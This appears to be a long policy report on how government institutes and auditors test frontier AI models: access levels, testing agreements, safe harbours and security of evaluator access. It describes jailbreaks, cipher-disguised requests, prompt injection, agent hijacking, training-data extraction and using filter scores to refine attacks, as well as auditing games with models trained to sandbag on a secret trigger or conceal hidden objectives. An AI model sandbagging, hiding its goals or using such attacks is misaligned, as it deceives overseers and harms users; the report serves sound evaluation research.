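Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable US models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better way to compare the models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

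UK AISI planned to run its standard tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The early results were still useful because they gave defenders a first estimate before anyone could download the model.

The comparison also depended on the US developers' cooperation. The US models ran with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, disabled so that refusals would not lower their scores. CAISI made the same arrangement when it compared GLM-5.2 with US models. Ordinary customers cannot have these safeguards switched off. An institute can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but to measure how far it trails the best closed models, it needs those models' developers to cooperate.

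### What an ordinary account shows

By the spring of 2024, UK AISI had tested one model before its release. In April it turned to publicly available models, testing hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), even basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) defeated the safeguards, and some models could supply knowledge with harmful uses.

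An ordinary account is often the best tool for finding out what users receive. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 answers. Special access would have made this test worse, because the broadcasters wanted to know what the public was being told.

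Customers can sometimes discover things that the developer has not disclosed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data with about $200 of queries (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They asked the model to repeat one word forever, and after a while it began to output the passages.

Filters make an account much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities. Suppose a tester sets 100 hacking tasks, a filter blocks 60, and the model solves 20 of the other 40. Without the filter, the model might have solved none of the blocked tasks or all of them, so its true score is between 20 and 80. The tester cannot assume that the blocked tasks resemble the rest, because a good filter blocks the most dangerous ones.

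CAISI tested US models in two forms. It measured their abilities with system-level safeguards disabled, and it tested the safeguards on the versions available to the public. A paying customer could attempt only the second kind of test.

Testing a hosted model also exposes the test questions to the provider. CAISI used cloud-based APIs to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it had to send even tasks from its unpublished benchmarks to outside servers. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the tasks or train on them, but the tester has no easy way to check whether the provider complies. The tester must also trust that the API serves the model the provider advertises.

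### Terms of service and closed accounts

Most developers let customers measure how well a model does mathematics or writes software, but their terms restrict attacks on its safeguards. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to bypass its protective measures. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking for harmful output without prior authorisation. Google's policy on generative AI banned circumventing safety filters, though Google said it might make exceptions for scientific and educational work. Under all three, a tester who wanted to be sure of following the rules had to ask the company first.

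A developer can enforce its terms by closing a tester's account. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, described one case in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). Southen had shown that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

Some models are not on general sale. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this approach, which it associated with Anthropic's Mythos. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. Because of the registration requirement, an anonymous buyer cannot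 test the models that most need independent testing.

Developers have a serious reason for these restrictions. A request for working attack code looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. UK AISI lists monitoring, filters and user bans among the protections a developer loses once it publishes a model's weights. If anyone could escape a ban by saying they were testing, those protections would be much weaker for closed models too.

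### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish researchers from criminals. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues argued that developers' terms discouraged honest safety research because researchers feared lawsuits and losing their accounts. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but chose who could join.

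They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Software companies had long made similar promises to people who look for security holes. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. It could do this by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a fair and independent appeal.

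Vetting by a third party addresses much of the developers' objection, since a criminal could not get the exemption simply by claiming it. It also prevents the company being tested from choosing its testers. The proposal would make testing through an ordinary account safer for the tester, but it would not switch off filters, reveal a model's internals or open a model that the developer sells only to approved customers.

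Developers and governments have adopted parts of the idea. In October 2024, however, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI safety and bias, partly because the main barriers came from companies' terms rather than copyright law. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, but often only people they had invited or approved. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

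## What does access to a model's internals add?

Deeper access helps most when an evaluator has to rule out something hidden in a model, such as an ability that doesn't appear in tests. It helps much less in measuring how often a system harms its users. In experiments with hidden behaviour, evaluators have gained more from training a model themselves, or seeing its training data, than from reading its internal calculations.

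### The ladder of access

A developer can grant access in steps, from seeing a model's ordinary answers to examining its weights and talking with the developer's staff, though not necessarily in this order.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What does the system do with the prompts we tried? | Its response to every other prompt |
| Output probabilities and unedited reasoning | How likely was a different answer, and what did the model write on the way? | Calculations that never reach the text |
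| Fine-tuning | Can a little training bring out an ability the model did not show? | Whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it |
| Versions without safeguards | What can the model do when nothing blocks it? | Underperformance that does not look like a refusal |
| Activations, gradients and weights | What is the model calculating, and which inputs make it fail? | The meaning of many internal numbers, and how they came about |
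| Documents and staff | How did the developer build and test the model, and what did it find? | Whatever the developer leaves out |

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can try a tiny share of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 10^47 different ten-fragment prompts. Evaluators therefore choose prompts that seem relevant, and they miss failures that occur only on other prompts.

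Output probabilities make rare answers easier to measure. Suppose a harmful reply consists of three fragments, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, each conditional on the fragments before it. The chance of the whole reply is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can calculate this directly, while one who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. However, the calculation covers only one wording, and the same harmful advice could be worded in thousands of ways.

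Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the unedited reasoning can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal or an apparent failure from a real lack of ability.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator supplies. Each step changes the weights slightly:

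new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using a gradient computed from its errors on a set of examples, which makes the wanted answers more likely. The developer can run this training on its own servers without showing the evaluator the weights. If a model fails a hard chemistry test and then passes after training on a few worked answers, it probably had the knowledge already, because a few answers can't teach a whole subject. If the training used thousands of examples, the evaluator could no longer tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from them.

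Versions without safeguards answer requests that the public version would refuse. In the earlier example, an evaluator could run all 100 hacking tasks instead of the 40 that the filter let through. The evaluator can also compare the two versions to see how much the safeguards achieve.

With the activations, an evaluator can build a probe, a simple formula that looks for one thing in the model's internal numbers:

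score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one point in the network. The evaluator records them while the model answers honestly and while it follows an instruction to lie, then fits w₁ to wₙ and b so that lies score high and honest answers score low. A high score in a later test suggests that the model may be lying, but the probe may have learned to detect some other difference between the two sets of examples.

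Gradients speed up the search for inputs that make a model fail. Without them, an evaluator needs about 1,000 runs to measure how each of 1,000 input numbers affects a result, changing one number at a time. The gradient gives all 1,000 effects in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly to look for bad behaviour that no known prompt produces, though a failure found this way might never occur in use. Evaluators who have a copy of the weights can do all of this in private.

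Developers can give evaluators varying amounts of outside-the-box access, through documents and staff. A cautious developer might only confirm or deny a statement. Charnock and colleagues report, for instance, that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open developer would share full reports and transcripts, so the evaluator could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that meaningful assurance requires independent access to such non-public information about both the organisation and its technology.

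Charnock and colleagues combine the steps into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues also use. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, is for a significant jump in capability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

The labels are imprecise, however. Charnock and colleagues count unedited reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it at AL2. Readers of a test report need to know exactly what access the evaluators had and for how long. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, however deep their access.

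### The argument over black-box audits

In early 2024, researchers and a working auditor disagreed about how much of this access an audit needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) based their case partly on logic. An auditor can find failures by querying a model, but no finite number of queries can show that there are none unless the auditor also assumes something about the untested inputs. Understanding the model's internal computation could justify such an assumption.

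One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With access to the model's activations (its internal numbers), the auditor can also test whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has nothing to base pandering on, and this is better evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. The result still depends on the classifier, since a better one might find what the first one missed.

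Casper and colleagues listed other weaknesses of black-box audits. Auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their choice of prompts can bias the result, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those tests alone. Explanations that auditors build from queries are often unreliable, and language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. Queries also give the developer little guidance on how to fix problems. A shallow audit can do harm if it makes the public trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Casper and colleagues called deeper access necessary but not sufficient for a good audit.

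Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agreed with several of these descriptions but denied that they were flaws. She argued that an audit has to establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for engineers. In her view, an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to look for problems to fix, or to look only for problems that could be fixed. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons. She also denied that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they examine how a system treated actual people.

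The two sides had different problems in mind. O'Neil's example was a healthcare algorithm's treatment of black patients. Three of the authors she was answering worked at Apollo Research, which looks for models that pursue secret aims.

For harm that has already happened, O'Neil's approach works well. Suppose a hospital's algorithm wrongly turns down 5% of the patients in some group, and an auditor has the records of 1,000 of them. If p is the rate and n the number of records, then:

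margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The auditor can estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Access to the weights would not improve this estimate, because the records already contain the outcome that matters.

Counting failures is a poor way to detect a concealed tendency. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt has a combination of features that occurs once in a million prompts. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of meeting that combination, and needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance. Until the auditor meets it, the model passes every test consistently, as O'Neil requires. The auditor's odds would be much better with a good guess about the trigger, and worse if the model could recognise a test.

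O'Neil's reply also needs two qualifications. Her audits use historical data that companies hand over or regulators demand, so they rely on a kind of outside-the-box access. An unreleased model has no such history. Studying components separately can also matter to auditors, not only to engineers. If a filter alone prevents harm, the danger returns as soon as someone steals the weights or finds a way around the filter.

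### Small models that auditors can query thoroughly

Two experiments from November 2026 support O'Neil on prediction models. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a false relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rose once a meaningless laboratory value passed a threshold, and then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find it.

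When Astra had only the printed weights and no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and under the standard instructions it found one type of relationship in only one of three runs. With a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in all 27 runs where the tool gave it the weights and in all 12 where it could only query the network. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship.

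Liu and Yang also built a network like those O'Neil might audit. They trained it on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated these patients' risk. Astra found the affected group in all six runs with the tool.

These networks had 11 or 20 inputs, few enough for a program to explore them thoroughly. Nobody can do the same with a language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about concealed tendencies in the models that government institutes test.

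*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a similar test on 32 models trained on real patient data. An AI auditor that had access only to the models' predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that failed a later check, so a regulator could not have acted on its findings without more work.

### Auditing games

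Researchers use auditing games to study concealed tendencies in language models. One team trains a model to have such a tendency, and another team, which isn't told what it is, tries to find it. Because the organisers know what the tendency is, they can check the second team's answers, which they could not do with a real model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This fits the argument for deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

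*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run jointly by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do. An attacking team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the attackers had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to arouse suspicion.

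The auditors, also three or four people, had the weights throughout, but the rules limited how they could use them. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes on the activations. For the next 80, they could also train the models. At the end of each stage, they estimated the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | True behaviour | Estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
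|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before the auditors could train the models, they were right only about Oak. They suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only one fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates. Probes had correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but the attackers' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

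Training exposed Cedar, whose scores jumped after a single worked example. The auditors also cleared Maple, but changed their minds about Oak and finished with two right answers out of five, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The later analysis supports training access more strongly than the score does. Training on one correct example from the right task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and the auditors would probably have caught Oak if they had had time to train it on a hacking task. But training the models to stop refusing neither removed nor revealed the sandbagging, which suggests that a version without safeguards may not be enough to measure what a model can do.

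Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, and removal may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be.

The game was small, and the same auditors took part in both stages, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The attackers trained the underperformance into the models directly, as a dishonest developer might. This may make it harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident, but easier to remove by training than sandbagging that follows from a model's own goals. The rules helped the auditors by barring the attackers from training their models to defeat probes.

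Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

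The best tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the tested model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on models with the stronger form of training against confession. One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a tool that sorts activations into recognisable features, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

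An ordinary customer might not be able to repeat these results, because the best prompting tools let the agent do things that a chat interface doesn't, such as writing the start of the model's answer. The agent also used its tools poorly and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a more capable auditor might gain more from the internals. The researchers had added each behaviour with a short period of extra training, and a behaviour added this way may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually.

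Checking a model's training data can reveal problems that prompting misses. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits using only the model's outputs missed a narrow hidden loyalty, while a check of the training data exposed it.

None of these methods would justify a guarantee that a model is hiding nothing. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the weights and permission to train the models, and they still wrongly concluded that Oak was not sandbagging.

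### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A thief may be able to work out a model's weights without copying its files. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, so someone who could record enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might calculate the weights, much as one solves a set of simultaneous equations. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can reveal the size of a model's internal layers. An evaluator who works for several developers may also pass on know-how without meaning to.

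Hurel and colleagues asked experts how much each type of access contributes to each kind of security risk. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
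| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |

The ratings are indicative and concern private evaluators, not government regulators. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change internals the riskiest, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning belongs to this category, and it also helped the auditors most in the sandbagging game. A developer could reduce the danger by letting evaluators train a separate copy that no customer uses, although someone might still steal the copy.

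Sending prompts carries risks too, but developers already accept many of those risks from paying customers. Casper and colleagues say a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. Confidentiality agreements already bind employees and could also bind auditors. Financial auditors already work under rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside legal backing, a developer could enforce such agreements as firmly against visiting auditors as against its own staff.

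### Testing without taking a copy

Evaluators can study a model's internals without receiving the weights. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator writes a test, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results. An evaluator might submit a probe and receive its score for each answer but not the activations. OpenAI offered a limited form of this access when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API. Evaluators could also develop their tests on a mock model before submitting them for the real one.

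The interface has to block requests that would let someone reconstruct the weights, and the two sides may disagree about which requests those are. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling such disputes. In 2024 they considered it an open research problem to make an interface both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

Alternatively, a developer can give evaluators access to the weights in a secure room on its own premises, where they can use any method they like but can't easily take anything away. Nuclear inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also work on site. On-site testing is more flexible than testing through an API, but it costs more.

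Hurel and colleagues also recommend that developers issue credentials that expire automatically, require physical security keys, log each session, and screen the evaluator's staff. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy their data afterwards. Some of these measures have drawbacks for the evaluator. For example, a log that would help identify a thief also lets the developer see how the test works.

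Secure enclaves might protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer could load the model and the evaluator the questions, and only the scores would come out. Charnock and colleagues report that all the parties currently have to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can use them routinely.

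CAISI has begun to study such methods. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026) of 27 March, it has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for secure computation between organisations. The two organisations plan to use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. Keeping benchmarks confidential would be valuable to CAISI, which has had to send even its unpublished tasks to outside servers when testing hosted models. The agreement covers research and the development of voluntary standards, and CAISI would still need a developer's consent to use these methods on a closed model.

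## What do the UK and US agreements give the testers?

The agreements let the British and American institutes test models before the public can use them, often in versions with fewer safeguards and with help from the developer's staff. Neither institute appears to have published the full text of a testing agreement. Most of what the public knows about the agreements comes from press releases, companies' accounts and news reports citing unnamed sources.

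### From Bletchley to the first agreements

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The commitment was not legally binding, and each company still had to work out the details with each government.

The British and American institutes first made an agreement with each other, in April 2024, to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The one-sentence notice does not specify whether a developer has to agree before one institute shares its access with the other.

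The US institute announced its first agreements with companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It was to receive "major new models" from both before and after their public release, according to wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether an update counts as "major" is open to argument. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

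### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

Late in 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, as they had done with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate tests on o1 in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with earlier models from both companies.

The US institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a gap small enough to be chance. More tasks would have reduced the uncertainty, but the institutes had limited time with o1 and did not say how many days. Their joint report called the findings preliminary because more time and resources could have changed the conclusions.

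UK AISI tries to save time by doing as much work as possible before it receives a model. Its staff design the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report, and reviewers approve the plan. The institute compares this to preregistration, in which scientists record their methods before they see any data. Planning ahead also makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards. The testers still have to adapt their prompts to the model once they receive it. To prevent leaks, staff use one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment test.

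The institute also asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, which follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It wanted to test this version alongside the one meant for release, switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tune the model through an API.

Its other main request was for regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluators, including about their internal test results, so that it could check its results against theirs.

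### What closer work found in 2025

By September 2025 the institutes had much of this access. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The lawyer Whittaker summarised the testers' findings in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

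Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some attacks used prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a system processes. Others disguised harmful requests, for example with ciphers, so that the filters did not recognise them. The testers also found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many harmful requests, and ways to improve an attack automatically. In response, Anthropic changed the architecture of its safeguards and repaired individual filters.

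The testers could see signals from the classifiers in real time, which helps an attacker a great deal. For example, a filter might score each message from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. An outsider who tries three disguises and is blocked each time learns little. A tester who sees scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 knows that the third disguise nearly worked and can build on it. The tester may therefore find in days a weakness that an outsider would take months to find, or never find. A successful attack with this help therefore doesn't show how easily a criminal could succeed without it.

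CAISI's work with OpenAI concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. Its testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks the agent into following the wrong instructions. The attack worked about half the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once:

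1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it helpful-only versions of the models and the written reasoning of the safety monitor, the system that checks for dangerous conversations. This reasoning shows testers why the monitor let a conversation through, for example because it classified a request as ordinary coursework. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities over repeated rounds. OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training.

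The repairs are good evidence that deep access helped, since the companies made them because of what the testers found. It is harder to judge how safe the products were afterward, because Whittaker's summary includes no count of the remaining flaws or measure of how hard the repaired safeguards were to break. The companies and the institutes also had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

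### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions to it and the administration's AI Action Plan. The main official source is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI at the same time, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

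| Subject | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary collaboration | Voluntary agreements |
| Companies | Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI; Google DeepMind for at least one model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Testing before and after release | Both | Both |
| Classified testing | No public description | The agreements support it |
| Reduced safeguards | OpenAI supplied such versions in 2025 | Developers "frequently" supply such versions |
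| Information from developers | Non-public tools and details of safeguards | Information-sharing, without published details |
| Feedback to developers | Findings before release, and repeated rounds of testing and repair | Findings that support voluntary improvements |

These entries come mostly from the institutes and the companies. The Google DeepMind entry is based on a question in the British Parliament about Gemini 3.

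A spokesperson described the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what the parties intend to do. Many are not enforceable in court, but that depends on the wording, and outsiders can't check the wording of these.

Microsoft described its plans in more detail than most developers. It plans to work with both institutes on testing its models, assessing safeguards, and reducing risks to national security and public safety. It will also develop shared testing datasets and workflows with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Shared datasets could make results easier to compare, but a developer that helps build a test knows its contents.

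Classified testing matters because some test questions are secret. An evaluator testing whether a model could help design a weapon may need questions based on secret research, and can't send those to a company's ordinary servers. CAISI's role in this work is unclear. The agreements support testing in classified environments, but NIST assigns CAISI the lead only in unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may lead the classified ones. NIST allows evaluators from across government to take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

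By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the evaluations began after the first agreements in August 2024. NIST did not list the models or say how many were tested before release. A quick automated test and several weeks of expert attacks could each count as one evaluation, so the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly CAISI has examined any model.

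### The White House's own testing framework

A month later President Trump created a second route for early access, led mainly by security agencies. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told them to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) is to help develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has an advisory role.

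Under the order, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government has to respect conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it under the order from 30 January, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum. A developer that offered five days would still comply with the order, and five days is too short for UK AISI's standard tests.

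Officials briefed selected companies on the framework on 4 August and told them the White House would not publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the finished framework was still unpublished.

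The only outline of the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on who could use them and detailed access logs. Officials reportedly asked companies to send versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

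If this account is right, the framework covers the models that an institute can't download. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it would mean that the government might not see a powerful open model until its public release.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that the secrecy might keep firms outside the briefing from taking part, because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, feared instead that companies would have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private.

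### The pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up four layers of control over their most advanced models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it.
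2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The third layer concerns outside testing. The auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This differs from measuring what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a company's filter blocks every request on its list of dangerous subjects without asking whether the list is complete, or whether the model would be dangerous if someone stole it.

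None of the four layers gives CAISI a role. Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted. A developer could meet the third commitment by hiring a firm that no public body has approved.

The pact and the CAISI agreements also have different members, so a company that has accepted one has not necessarily accepted the other. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the pact's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the pact but are not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI has announced.

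Trump called the pact "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pact a start. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

The pact originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in early December. The White House published them, and Stan (2026) reported them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for their board committees to have held a first review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

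### What the public cannot see

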